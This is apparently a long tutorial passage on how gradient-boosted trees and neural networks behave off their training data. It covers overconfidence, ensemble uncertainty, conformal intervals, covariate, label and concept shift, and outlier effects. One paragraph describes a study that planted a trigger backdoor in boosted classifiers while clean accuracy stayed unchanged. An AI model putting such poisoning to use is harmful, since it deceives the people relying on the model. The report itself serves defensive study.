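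A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the inputs. If you multiply almost any input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where each class score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have identical slopes in that region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, one score grows further and further above the others, and the probability of that class approaches 1. With two classes, the probability of default approaches either 0 or 1.

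Suppose the lender's network also predicts a 2% chance of default at €90,000, and that above that income its log-odds of default change by 0.02 for every additional €1,000.

| Income | Boosted trees | Network, log-odds falling | Network, log-odds rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| €90,000 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| €120,000 | 2% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| €200,000 | 2% | 0.2% | 16% |
| €10 million | 2% | about 10⁻⁸⁸ | 100% |

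The slope at the edge of the data determines whether the model predicts that the richest applicant is certain to repay or certain to default, and a few high earners may set that slope.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that image pixels are bounded, and so are percentages. If an analyst caps incomes at €100,000 before they enter the network, its predictions above that level become as flat as the trees'.

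Some other models lose confidence far from their training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training records, gives each of K classes a probability close to 1/K far from all the records. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds to a ReLU network an extra class that dominates the original ones far from the data. In *CCD*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that the confidence of TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, fell with distance from its training rows on some tables, more steeply than that of trees, but rose on three others.

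### Which behaviour does more harm

If the lender uses the probability in a calculation, the network's growing confidence is worse than the trees' constant 2%. Suppose that 10% of applicants with incomes around €10 million default. The average logistic loss is 0.33 for a correct prediction of 10%, 0.41 for the trees' 2%, and about 20 for the network with falling log-odds. On a loan of €1 million with nothing recovered after default, the expected loss is €100,000. Using the trees' probability gives €20,000, and using the network's gives practically nothing.

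If the lender uses the probability to decide which applications a person should check, the usual rule is to send the uncertain ones, but neither model is safe to use this way. Haas and Hüllermeier trained groups of LightGBM models and groups of neural networks on 23 tables, then added rows from an unrelated dataset about songs. They checked whether the models' average data uncertainty was higher for the songs. On a table of white wines, the AUROC was 0.71 for the boosted trees and 0.00 for the networks, so the networks were more confident about practically every song than about any wine.

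Haas and Hüllermeier explain the trees' better result by noting that a foreign row falls into an existing leaf, which may hold a mix of classes and so give an unconfident prediction. But the leaf may also be nearly pure, like the lender's outermost leaf, where 98% of loans were repaid. On ESL, a table of job applicants, the boosted trees' AUROC was only 0.08, so they too were usually more confident about the songs than about the applicants.

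The networks at least err consistently, and a rule that flags extreme confidence would have caught most of the songs. But such a rule is hard to use, because a good classifier is also very confident about many ordinary records. It would also miss the applicant with €120,000, whose prediction of 1.1% looks unremarkable.

### Ensembles of boosted models

The standard way to estimate knowledge uncertainty is to fit several models to the same data with some randomness and see how much their predictions differ. For classification, the measure is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, where the entropy of a probability p is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). If two models both predict 50%, both terms are 0.69 and the difference is zero, so all the uncertainty is data uncertainty. If one predicts 2% and the other 98%, the average is still 50%, but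 each model's entropy is only 0.10, and the remaining 0.59 is knowledge uncertainty.

Malinin and colleagues applied this to ensembles of ten boosted models with 1,000 trees each, using a different random sample of the training records for each tree. In another version, they added random noise to the gradients. With enough rounds, this draws the models from a Bayesian posterior, a distribution that weights models by how well they fit the data and a prior assumption. They also tried a "virtual" ensemble, which takes less computation because it is made by cutting a single model short at ten points in the second half of its sequence of trees.

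The foreign records are rescaled rows from unrelated datasets, because real examples were hard to find. The table gives the AUROC for six of the eighteen datasets. The full ensemble uses random samples, and the virtual one uses noisy gradients.

| Dataset | One model, total uncertainty | Ten models, total uncertainty | Ten models, knowledge uncertainty | Virtual ensemble, knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
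| Kick | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Adult | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Amazon | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Energy | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Wine quality | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Kin8nm | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Knowledge uncertainty from ten models scored between 0.87 and 0.99 on the eight classification tables, but between 0.45 and 1.00 on the ten regression tables. The virtual ensemble was much less reliable because its members share most of their trees. *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression* (2025) states that virtual ensembles have no formal guarantees.

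These results seem to contradict *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* (2025), which describes boosted trees as poorly suited to measuring epistemic uncertainty because trees extrapolate badly. Both can be right, because how well boosted trees measure this uncertainty depends on how a record differs from the training data.

Suppose the lender fits ten models whose highest cuts on income lie between €75,000 and €85,000. Above €85,000, each model's prediction stops changing with income, and the ten predictions range from 1.7% to 2.4%. The spread is therefore the same at €10 million as at €90,000, and the ensemble's estimate of knowledge uncertainty is equally low for both. Malinin and colleagues observed this on simulated data, where the models' behaviour at the boundary extended outward. Wang and colleagues give the same reason for the overly narrow intervals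 of standard BART models. BART draws many different trees, but none can have a cut beyond the training range, so the intervals do not widen enough there.

New combinations of familiar values are easier to detect. For the flat with both a balcony and parking, stumps predicted 2 and deeper trees predicted 1, although both fitted the training flats. Models that differ in such choices will give different predictions for the unseen combination. Malinin and colleagues had their clearest success with new combinations. They simulated two categorical inputs with nine values each and left a heart-shaped block of the 81 combinations without training records. Knowledge uncertainty separated the block perfectly from the rest. The borrowed rows in their other tests also combined values that rarely or never occur together in the training data, which probably explains much of the good detection there.

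Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, used a more natural example. They trained models to predict a numerical outcome for white wines, then checked whether estimated knowledge uncertainty was higher for red wines than for held-out white wines. They repeated the comparison with red and white wines matched on distance from the training data.

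| Method | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, matched on distance |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, posterior sampling | 0.795 | 0.540 |
| NGBoost, fitted to random resamples | 0.862 | 0.519 |
| CatBoost-KGB | 0.969 | 0.572 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Mahalanobis distance, no model | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Distance to 10 nearest records, no model | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

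NGBoost is a boosting method that predicts a variance as well as a mean, and CatBoost-KGB is a variant that approximates a Gaussian process. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a record is from the average training record, allowing for the spread and correlation of the inputs. No boosted method beat Mahalanobis distance on the full set of wines. After matching, the boosted methods performed close to chance, even though a classifier trained on labelled examples of both colours could still tell the wines apart. This result comes from one pair of datasets, but it suggests that an ensemble of boosted models can miss foreign records that are not unusually far from the average training record.

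### Checking the inputs separately

Since plain distances did so well on the wines, the lender could check the inputs separately before using the prediction. The simplest check flags any application with a value outside the training range. It catches the income of €10 million but not a new combination of ordinary values. Distance to the nearest training records can catch both. Another option is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags records that take only a few splits to separate from the rest.

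All these checks measure whether a record is unusual, not whether the prediction is wrong. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark of 14 tables around this difference. For example, a detector for a marketplace should accept a new seller's listing if its product category appears in the training data, and flag it otherwise. Distance to the nearest records reached an average AUROC of 0.74, while Mahalanobis distance and an isolation forest each reached 0.71. In a related test, 13 of 14 detectors gave higher alarm scores to valid records from new sources than to valid records from familiar ones.

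Columns unrelated to the outcome make this worse, because they add to the distance without affecting the correct prediction. A lender that opens a branch in another town could get many false alarms about ordinary borrowers. Wu and colleagues' own detector, which combines several distances with the confidence of a tabular foundation model, raised the AUROC to 0.82. But at a threshold that classified 95% of one kind of record correctly, it misclassified about half of the other kind.

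### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts an interval around a model's prediction, with a guarantee about how often the interval contains the true value. It works with any model, and *ScoringBench* (2026) includes conformal versions of XGBoost and CatBoost among the methods it compares.

Suppose an analyst wants 90% intervals for rents and holds out 99 flats from training. The analyst sorts the 99 absolute errors from smallest to largest, and the 90th is €80, so the interval for a new flat is the prediction plus or minus €80. The 90% guarantee assumes that the new flat and the held-out flats are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 flats is equally probable. The new flat's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but the intervals will be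 wide.

The guarantee holds only if the new flat comes from the same source as the held-out ones. If the held-out flats measure between 30 and 90 square metres, the interval for a flat of 200 square metres is €1,320 to €1,480, while extending the trend gives €3,000. The intervals for the heavily glazed buildings failed for the same reason. The guarantee is also an average over all new records. If one flat in a hundred is very large, the intervals can miss the rent of every very large flat and still contain 90% of all rents.

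Wang and colleagues make a similar point about resampling methods such as jackknife+, which bases its intervals on models each fitted with one record left out. These methods can improve the intervals of tree models but do not solve the extrapolation problem. Under covariate shift, the analyst can give more weight to held-out records that resemble the new ones, but this works only if such records exist.

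Choosing the held-out records differently can help with some shifts. A lender that expects to open new branches can hold out whole branches instead of random loans, to measure the model's errors at unfamiliar branches. Wu and colleagues calibrate their detector this way and show that it is valid if the old and new groups are random draws from the same population. But if no branch has lent to anyone earning more than €100,000, holding out branches doesn't measure the model's error on an applicant earning €10 million, and a simple range check is more useful.

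## How covariate, label and concept shift each affect a boosted model

A boosted model can also fail on records that lie well inside its training range. The mix of records, the frequency of the outcome, or the relation between inputs and outcome may have changed since training. Each change needs a different correction, and the wrong one can make predictions worse than leaving the model uncorrected.

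### Leaves that average over two groups

Covariate shift can harm a boosted model because each tree gives every record in a leaf the same value, which only approximates the relation between inputs and outcome. Suppose a leaf holds 100 training records, 90 from a group whose true outcome is 10 and 10 from a group whose true outcome is 20. Under squared loss, the best value for the leaf is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. If the proportions are reversed after deployment, the best value is 19, but the model still predicts 11. Its average squared error rises from 9 to 73.

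Later trees can separate the groups if some input distinguishes them. With λ = 1, the split between them has a gain of 413, so the algorithm is likely to find it eventually. The groups stay together if training stops too early or the smaller one has too few records. For example, LightGBM by default creates no leaf with fewer than 20 records, so it could not isolate the group of ten.

If no column in the table distinguishes the groups, the shift is concept shift rather than covariate shift. Records with the same inputs now have a different average outcome, even though neither group has changed. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on which columns the analyst collected.

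Covariate shift can also lower a model's score even when no better model is possible. In the lender's example, salaried borrowers default at 4% and self-employed borrowers at 20%, so the best yes-or-no guess for everyone is "will repay". When the self-employed share rises from 25% to 50%, the accuracy of that guess falls from 92% to 88%, and no other model with the same information could do better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, account for this by dividing the old model's error on the new data by the error of the best model fitted to the new data, then subtracting 1. Here both errors are 12%, so the result is 0.

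### Importance weighting

The standard correction for covariate shift is to give more weight to training records that are common in use. If p(x) is the density of inputs in training and q(x) the density in use, each record gets the weight

r(x) = q(x) / p(x)

The weighted average of the training losses then estimates the model's average loss in deployment. In the leaf above, the weights are 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for the larger group and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the smaller one, and the weighted average outcome is 19.

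Boosting multiplies each record's gradient and Hessian by its weight. At a prediction of 11, the larger group's weighted gradients sum to +10 and the smaller group's to −810, while the weighted Hessians sum to 100. The leaf value is 800/101 = 7.92, so a full step raises the prediction to 18.92. The weights also enter the gain formula, so the algorithm makes more splits where the new records are.

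The analyst can estimate these weights without outcomes for the new records, for example by pooling the old and new records and training a classifier to tell them apart. If the pool contains equal numbers of both and the classifier gives a record a 90% chance of being new, that record's weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9. Liu and colleagues use XGBoost as this classifier.

Large weights make the estimate less stable. A common measure of this is the effective number of records, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the leaf, this is 100²/811 = 12.3, so the weighted average is about as noisy as an average of 12 records. A bad record with a large weight also does more damage. Mistyping one of the outcomes of 20 as 200 raises the unweighted average by 1.8 and the weighted one by 16.2.

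Capping the weights is a compromise. A cap of 3 lowers the leaf's weighted average from 19 to 17.5 and raises the effective number of records to 17.6.

Weighting cannot work where there are no training data. For a flat of 200 square metres, p(x) is zero, so the ratio is undefined and there is no training record to weight. Even with nearly all the weight on the 90-square-metre flat, the model would still predict about €1,400 for the 200-square-metre one.

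### Correcting for a new outcome frequency

Under label shift, a simple formula can correct the predictions without refitting the model. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients of whom 10% have a disease, then uses it in a clinic where 30% do. Bayes' rule writes the odds of disease for a patient with inputs x as a product:

odds of disease = [p(x | disease) / p(x | no disease)] × [p(disease) / p(no disease)]

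Label shift leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged, but here the prior odds rise from 0.1/0.9 to 0.3/0.7, a factor of 3.86. A predicted probability of 0.20 means odds of 0.25, so the corrected odds are 0.25 × 3.86 = 0.96 and the corrected probability is 0.49. In a boosted model, the analyst can apply this correction to every patient by adding ln 3.86 = 1.35 to the starting constant F₀, without changing the trees.

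The correction keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it doesn't change the AUROC. It matters when someone compares the predicted probability with a fixed threshold or uses it to calculate costs. It's also necessary when an analyst has duplicated records of a rare class to balance the training data. If fraud makes up 1% of real transactions but half of the training file, a predicted probability of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 1%.

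The formula assumes that the model's probabilities were accurate for the training population and that the distribution of inputs within each outcome has not changed. The lender's advertising campaign, which changed only the mix of borrowers, violates the second assumption. Correcting for label shift would multiply everyone's odds by 1.57, raising the predictions to 6.1% for salaried borrowers and 28.2% for self-employed borrowers. The average prediction would then be 17%, whereas the uncorrected model predicts the true average of 12%.

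If label shift holds, the analyst can estimate the new frequency before learning any new outcomes. Lipton and colleagues do this with the model's error rates on held-out training data. For example, a model might flag 70% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. If it flags 28% of the clinic's patients, the estimated share with the disease is (0.28 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10) = 30%.

Label shift can also make a model look better than it is. In this example, 44% of the flagged patients have the disease when its frequency is 10%, and 75% when it is 30%, although the model detects the disease no better than before. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*. Their XGBoost model predicted which emergency patients at a Southampton hospital would be admitted. When Covid arrived, the AUROC fell from 0.856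 to 0.826, but average precision, a measure based on the share of flags that are correct, improved because a larger share of patients needed admission. They could not tell whether covariate or concept shift caused the fall in AUROC.

Gardner and colleagues found that performance loss on tabular data is related to changes in how often each outcome occurs. Not every such change is strictly label shift, which requires the distribution of features within each class to stay the same, so the formula for correcting label shift would not necessarily recover the lost performance.

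### Why concept shift requires new outcomes

Reweighting the inputs cannot correct for concept shift. After the local employer closes, the mix of applicants is unchanged, so every importance weight is 1 and reweighting leaves the model unchanged. Other weights based on the inputs would not help either, because salaried loans in the training file default at 4% whatever their weight. The label-shift correction would predict a default rate of 6.1% for salaried borrowers, whose rate is now 9.3%, and 28.2% for the self-employed, whose rate is still 20%.

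The lender can't tell from the old loans and the new applications whether the closure raised the default rate to 9.3%, or whether most workers found new jobs and the rate stayed at 4%. The data are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only these data makes the same predictions in both and must be wrong in at least one. The lender needs some new outcomes, or outside knowledge of what has changed.

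### Which kind of shift occurs in real tables

Liu and colleagues used a method called DISDE to measure how much of a model's loss of accuracy comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relation between inputs and outcome. DISDE compares the old and new data on a shared mix of inputs, giving most weight to inputs that are common in both. To illustrate the calculation, suppose the lender's share of self-employed borrowers rises from 25% to 50% while the default rate of salaried borrowers rises from 4% to 10%. The model still predicts repayment for everyone.

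| Mix of borrowers | Default rates used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Training (75% salaried) | Old | 8.0% |
| Shared (64% salaried) | Old | 9.7% |
| Shared (64% salaried) | New | 13.6% |
| In use (50% salaried) | New | 15.0% |

The error rises by 7 percentage points in total. The middle step changes only the default rates and accounts for 3.9 of those points, so the method attributes 55% of the increase to the changed relation between inputs and defaults, and the rest to the changed inputs. The method can compare only inputs that occur in both datasets.

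The study used five datasets from the US census and traffic records, 22 learning methods and more than 86,000 model configurations. The table shows seven of the comparisons and how much accuracy the best XGBoost configuration lost in each. The last column gives the R² of a linear fit that predicts accuracy on the new data from accuracy on the old data, across all methods and configurations.

| Prediction task | Shift | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share from changed relation | R², old and new accuracy |
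|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved home in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
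| Income above $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last row is an artificial covariate shift, which Liu and colleagues created by reversing the proportions of younger and older people. Where the relation between features and label changed most, accuracy on held-out data from the original distribution usually did not reliably predict which model would do well on the shifted data.

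They also examined 169 pairs of old and new datasets in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. A change in the relation between features and label caused most of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs according to the detailed results, though the paper's introduction gives 80%. The pairs are not independent, since many share the same training state or city. The result also depends on which datasets are compared. In five older benchmarks that train on one demographic group and test on another, the relation mostly stayed the same.

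The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to eight datasets and 45 methods. Changed relations between features and label were again the most common cause, and algorithms designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. Most of these algorithms guard against a range of possible shifts without using data from the new population, so the comparison does not directly test importance weighting.

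Liu and colleagues suspect that missing columns explain much of the changed relation, and they tested this for California and Puerto Rico. They fitted one XGBoost model to each place and used a shallow tree to find the people for whom the two models disagreed most. Most were college-educated and worked in fields such as business, finance and education. Such jobs often depend on communication, and Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish, so the researchers added a census column on English proficiency. This reduced XGBoost's loss of accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1, but adding the same column made no significant difference when they applied Californian models to South Dakota.

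Adding 250 labelled records from Puerto Rico improved accuracy more when they came from the group with the largest disagreement than when they came from the whole population. A small labelled sample from the new place was also useful for choosing a model's settings.

### A relation that changed within five days

*Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports a more complete failure in data on gene activity. Each record is one RNA transcript, and XGBoost's only input was the transcript's abundance in a sample of cells. The outcome was a fixed score based on the change between day 2 and day 7 of an experiment.

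| Training inputs | Test inputs | XGBoost R² |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | Day 2, same cell line | 0.377 |
| Day 2, another cell line | Day 2 | 0.340 |
| Day 2 | Day 7, same cell line | −0.155 |

The outcomes were the same in all three tests, so their frequency cannot have changed. But the relation between abundance and outcome changed, with a rank correlation of −0.47 on day 2 and practically zero on day 7. Ridge regression and a random forest also failed on day 7, so the problem was not specific to boosting.

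Part of this is probably because the score subtracts the day 2 measurement from the day 7 one, so a high day 2 value tends to lower it and a high day 7 value tends to raise it. The sequencing method also changed, from messenger-RNA on day 2 to total-RNA on day 7. When Shoeibi and colleagues recomputed the scores from separate transcripts, ridge regression and the random forest reached an R² of only 0.05 to 0.08 even on day 2, and transfer between cell lines failed too. They did not repeat this check with XGBoost. The experiment clearly shows a model failing when the relation changes, but it is weak evidence about how gene activity changes over time.

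### Hospital models during the pandemic

A cancer centre at the University of Pennsylvania has used an algorithm since January 2019 to identify outpatients with at least a 10% risk of dying within 180 days, so that clinicians can talk with them about the care they want. *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization* describes the health system's 180-day mortality algorithm as a gradient boosting machine. In *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that the share of deaths the algorithm failed to predict rose from 41.0% before the pandemic to 57.5% in the second half of 2020.

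Overall mortality was similar in both periods, so a change in outcome frequency does not explain the failure. But patients were having fewer laboratory tests, and the share of visits with no preceding test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. The average predicted risk was 1.5% for these visits and 14.0% for the others. Before the pandemic, a missing test probably meant that a doctor had seen no need for one. During the pandemic, some seriously ill patients may have skipped tests to avoid the hospital. If so, both the inputs and their relation to mortality had changed, and weighting alone could not have corrected the model.

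A model can also keep ranking patients well while its probabilities become less accurate. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained XGBoost on 133,814 emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then simulated its use from 2018 to 2023. Without retraining, its average AUROC was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 on the earlier data, so monitoring AUROC alone would not have revealed a problem. But when they added up the patients' probabilities to predict how many beds the hospital would need, the average daily error rose from 0.04 beds to 7.42. At about 208 visits a day, an error of 7.42 beds corresponds to an error of only 3.6 percentage points in the average probability.

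### Retraining and its delay

Retraining on recent outcomes can correct all three kinds of shift if the new relation lasts long enough to learn. In the Australian simulation, retraining every six months reduced the bed error to 4.02 and retraining every three months reduced it to 4.48, but the difference between the two was not statistically clear. The error still grew over the years under both schedules. Williams and colleagues retrained on all earlier data, and each quarter added about 19,000 visits to the initial 134,000, so recent changes had limited influence.

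The lender has the same problem, and it also has to wait for outcomes. Suppose it needs 12 months to see whether a loan defaults, and its training file holds two years of loans from before the employer closed. The lender won't know the outcomes of the first full quarter of new loans until 15 months after the closure. Adding these loans to the file raises the predicted default rate for salaried borrowers only from 4% to 4.6%, when the true rate is 9.3%. Two years after the closure, with four quarters of new loans in the file, the prediction is 5.8%. Training only on the new loans removes this bias but leaves far fewer records, and the relation may have changed again in the meantime.

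The wait for outcomes is shorter in some fields, but it rarely disappears. In Wong and Barahona (2023), *Online learning techniques for prediction of temporal tabular datasets with regime changes*, boosted trees predict each week how stocks will rank by return over the next 20 or 60 trading days, so outcomes for the most recent weeks are always missing. Wong and Barahona improved their results without refitting the trees, partly by switching to whichever models had recently done well. This adapts faster than retraining, but it still relies on outcomes that arrive late.

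*Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (King, Farrington and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at a London teaching hospital that emails bed planners a forecast four times a day. Its XGBoost models estimate each emergency patient's chance of admission. In late 2020, the hospital introduced same-day emergency care to avoid unnecessary admissions, so some patients who would previously have been admitted might now not be. King and colleagues therefore trained the live models only on data from November 2020 onward. Every night, they also update their estimates of how long patients wait for admission, using only the past six weeks of data.

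The XGBoost models relied on similar inputs before and during the pandemic, which King and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. This evidence is indirect, because the important inputs can stay the same while the risk associated with them changes. Forecasts for the eight hours after 4 p.m. were off by an average of 4.0 admissions before the pandemic, and by 4.2 with models trained on pandemic data. But as a share of actual admissions, the error rose from 17% to 30%, only slightly better than the 33% error of a simple six-week average. By July 2021, the restarted training data covered only eight months, so it did not include a full year of seasonal changes.

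## How a few corrupted records change the fitted trees

Retraining on recent outcomes helps only if the new records are correct. Under squared loss, one corrupted outcome can change a boosted model's predictions by any amount. The trees may confine the error to a narrow range of inputs or spread it to neighbouring records. If the corrupted record is at the edge of the data, the error also affects predictions beyond that edge.

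### Influence and breakdown point

Besides the breakdown point, statisticians use the influence function, which gives the effect of a very small amount of contamination at a chosen value x. Let D be the distribution of the good data, T(D) the estimate computed from it, and ε the fraction of records replaced by the value x. As *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) explains, the influence function is a derivative, the change in the estimate per unit of contamination as ε shrinks to zero:

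influence(x) = lim [T((1 − ε)D + ε·x) − T(D)] / ε

Replacing a fraction ε of the data with the value x changes a mean of μ to (1 − ε)μ + εx. The influence of x is the derivative of this estimate with respect to ε, which is x − μ and grows without limit as x does. The median is less sensitive to outliers because the influence of any one value on it is bounded.

Under squared loss, one corrupted record can change a leaf value by any amount, just as it can change a mean. The value of a leaf with n records is the sum of their errors divided by n + λ, where λ is the penalty. In a leaf of 20 records with λ = 1, raising one outcome by 1,000 raises the leaf value by 1,000/21, or about 47.6, and raising it by a million raises the leaf value by about 47,600. A larger penalty reduces these changes but sets no upper limit on them.

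*Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) defines the breakdown point by counting added records instead of altered ones. Under this definition, the mean of N good records has a breakdown point of 1/(N + 1), the worst possible value. The paper also notes that an estimate that ignores the data has a breakdown point of 1, so a high breakdown point alone does not make a method useful.

Adding up many trees does not limit the effect of an extreme outcome. If one outcome grows far beyond the others, its error dominates the gradients, and the leaf values around it grow in proportion. Wrong class labels need a separate analysis because a yes-or-no outcome cannot be arbitrarily extreme.

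### One outlier over a hundred rounds

Suppose every outcome in a table should be 0, but one is recorded as 1,000. The model starts by predicting 0, the median outcome, and uses a step size of 0.1. Boosting with squared loss usually starts from the mean instead. Ju and Salibián-Barrera (2020) warn in *Robust Boosting for Regression Problems* that this may work badly when there are atypical records. In a table of 1,000 records, though, the mean would be only 1, and later trees would correct it.

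If each tree puts the outlier in its own leaf and there is no penalty on leaf values, the leaf value equals the remaining error. The model adds a tenth of that value, so the error falls by 10% per round, and after 100 rounds the prediction is 1,000 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰) = 999.97. With XGBoost's default penalty of λ = 1, the leaf value is half the remaining error, so the error falls by 5% per round.

If the outlier instead shares a leaf with the same 19 clean records in every tree, all 20 get the same prediction, which approaches their average outcome of 50.

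| Rounds | Outlier alone, no penalty | Outlier alone, λ = 1 | Outlier with 19 zeros, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 651 | 401 | 31.6 |
| 50 | 995 | 923 | 49.7 |
| 100 | 999.97 | 994 | 50.0 |

In the first two cases, the model memorises the outlier and still predicts the other training records correctly. In the last case, it spreads the outlier's effect and predicts 50 for 19 records that should get 0.

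Whether memorisation or spreading is worse depends on how error is measured. Suppose new records are equally likely to resemble any of the 20. With memorisation, one prediction in 20 is off by about 1,000 and the rest are right. With spreading, every prediction is off by 50. The average absolute error is about 50 in both cases, but the average squared error is about 50,000 with memorisation and 2,500 with spreading.

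Memorisation is also harder to notice. In *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree*, Lin, Chung and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in boosted classifiers by adding training records that contained a particular pattern of inputs, called a trigger. On a table of handwritten digits, accuracy on ordinary test records was 96.21% without the planted records and 96.27% with them, but the attack's success rate on test records with the trigger rose from 8.91% to 100%. Checking accuracy on ordinary records would not have revealed that the model had learned the planted ones.

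The way an outlier's effect spreads resembles a known weakness of smoothing methods, which estimate a curve by averaging the records in a window around each point. Under squared loss, one outlier biases the curve at every point whose window contains it, an effect Uehara (2026) calls "functional smearing" in *SHIFT*. A leaf acts like a window with hard edges, so an outlier in a leaf biases that leaf's prediction for every point that falls in it.

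### When the trees can isolate an outlier

LightGBM's default minimum of 20 records per leaf often doesn't force the model to spread an outlier's effect over other records. Suppose the model has one input and the outlier is in the middle of its range. One tree can cut just below the outlier and another just above it, with hundreds of records on both sides of each cut. The sum of the two trees can then be high for the outlier alone.

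If the outlier instead has the largest input in the table, every leaf that contains it must also contain at least the 19 records with the next-largest inputs. These 20 records therefore always share a leaf, and their prediction approaches 50.

Binning can also make an outlier harder to isolate. If a table has 100,000 records and XGBoost sorts an input into 256 bins, each bin holds about 390 records. No cut on that input can separate records in the same bin, so isolating one of them requires cuts on several inputs. In exploratory tests, Aragón Mladosich and Croux found LightGBM considerably more vulnerable to outliers than XGBoost, and they suggest that LightGBM's binning may be part of the reason. Their XGBoost models tried every possible cut instead of using bins, so XGBoost with its default bins might have done worse.

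### How an extreme error captures splits

An outlier also affects where the trees split. The gain formula squares the sum of the gradients in each leaf, which gives large errors disproportionate weight. With λ = 1, a leaf holding a single record with an error of 1,000 contributes 1,000²/2 = 500,000 to the gain, before the factor of one half. A leaf of n records, each with an error of 10, contributes about 100n, so it would need about 5,000 records to match the outlier.

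In the example of the six flats, suppose someone enters the rent of the 40-square-metre flat as €7,000 instead of €700. The average rent, which is the starting prediction, rises from €1,000 to €2,050, and the gains change as follows.

| Cut (m²) | Gain, correct rents | Gain, one mistyped rent |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5.33 | 70.08 |
| 45 | 13.07 | 326.67 |
| 60 | 20.25 | 126.56 |
| 75 | 13.07 | 52.27 |
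| 85 | 5.33 | 14.08 |

The mistyped rent moves the best cut from 60 square metres to 45, which puts the 30-square-metre flat in the same leaf as the error. The first six trees all cut there and raise the prediction for the smallest flat from €2,050 to €2,643, although its true rent is €600.

The seventh tree splits at 35 square metres and starts to bring that prediction back down. With enough rounds, the model predicts €7,000 for every flat between 35 and 45 square metres and the other five flats' own rents for them. In this example, the model spreads the effect of the corrupted record to other flats before it memorises the record, so a model stopped after a few rounds predicts the wrong rent for every flat.

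A smaller learning rate lets an outlier take up splits over more rounds. At a rate of 0.1, an error of 1,000 on a record isolated in its own leaf takes 44 rounds to fall below 10 without a penalty, and 90 rounds with λ = 1. If each tree has a single split, a tree that uses it to isolate the outlier learns little about the other records. A tree of depth six can make up to 63 splits, so it can isolate an outlier and still have most of its splits left.

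### Do trees resist outliers in the inputs?

Textbooks often recommend trees because extreme input values have little effect on them, which is true in one important sense. A cut only separates records below a threshold from records above it, so the groups a tree can form depend on the order of the input values, not their size. Converting square metres to square feet or taking logarithms preserves this order, so the gains and leaf values stay the same.

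A typing error that preserves the order is therefore almost harmless. If someone enters the 90-square-metre flat as 900, it is still the largest, and the predictions for the training records don't change. Only the last cut moves, from 85 square metres to 490. A new flat of 200 square metres now gets €1,300, the rent of the 80-square-metre flat, instead of €1,400. The same error would reduce the slope of a least-squares line from €14.29 per square metre to €0.61. Trees with linear regressions in their leaves lack this protection, because the regressions use the size of the inputs.

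The argument fails when the error changes the order, as in the earlier example of the 30-square-metre flat recorded as 300, with its rent unchanged at €600. The flat moves from one end of the range to the other, and after enough rounds the model gives it its own leaf, which covers everything above 195 square metres. The model then predicts a rent of €600 for a 200-square-metre flat, less than half its prediction for a 90-square-metre flat.

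An error at the edge of the input range is worse than one in the middle. The mistyped rent of €7,000 affected only flats between 35 and 45 square metres, because correct records on both sides bounded its leaf. An outermost leaf is unbounded on one side, so a bad record at the upper end determines the prediction for every larger flat. If its outcome is extreme, those predictions will be too. When the outlier of 1,000 has the largest input in its table, XGBoost can isolate it and predict about 994 for everything beyond it, while LightGBM's minimum leaf size reduces this prediction to 50.

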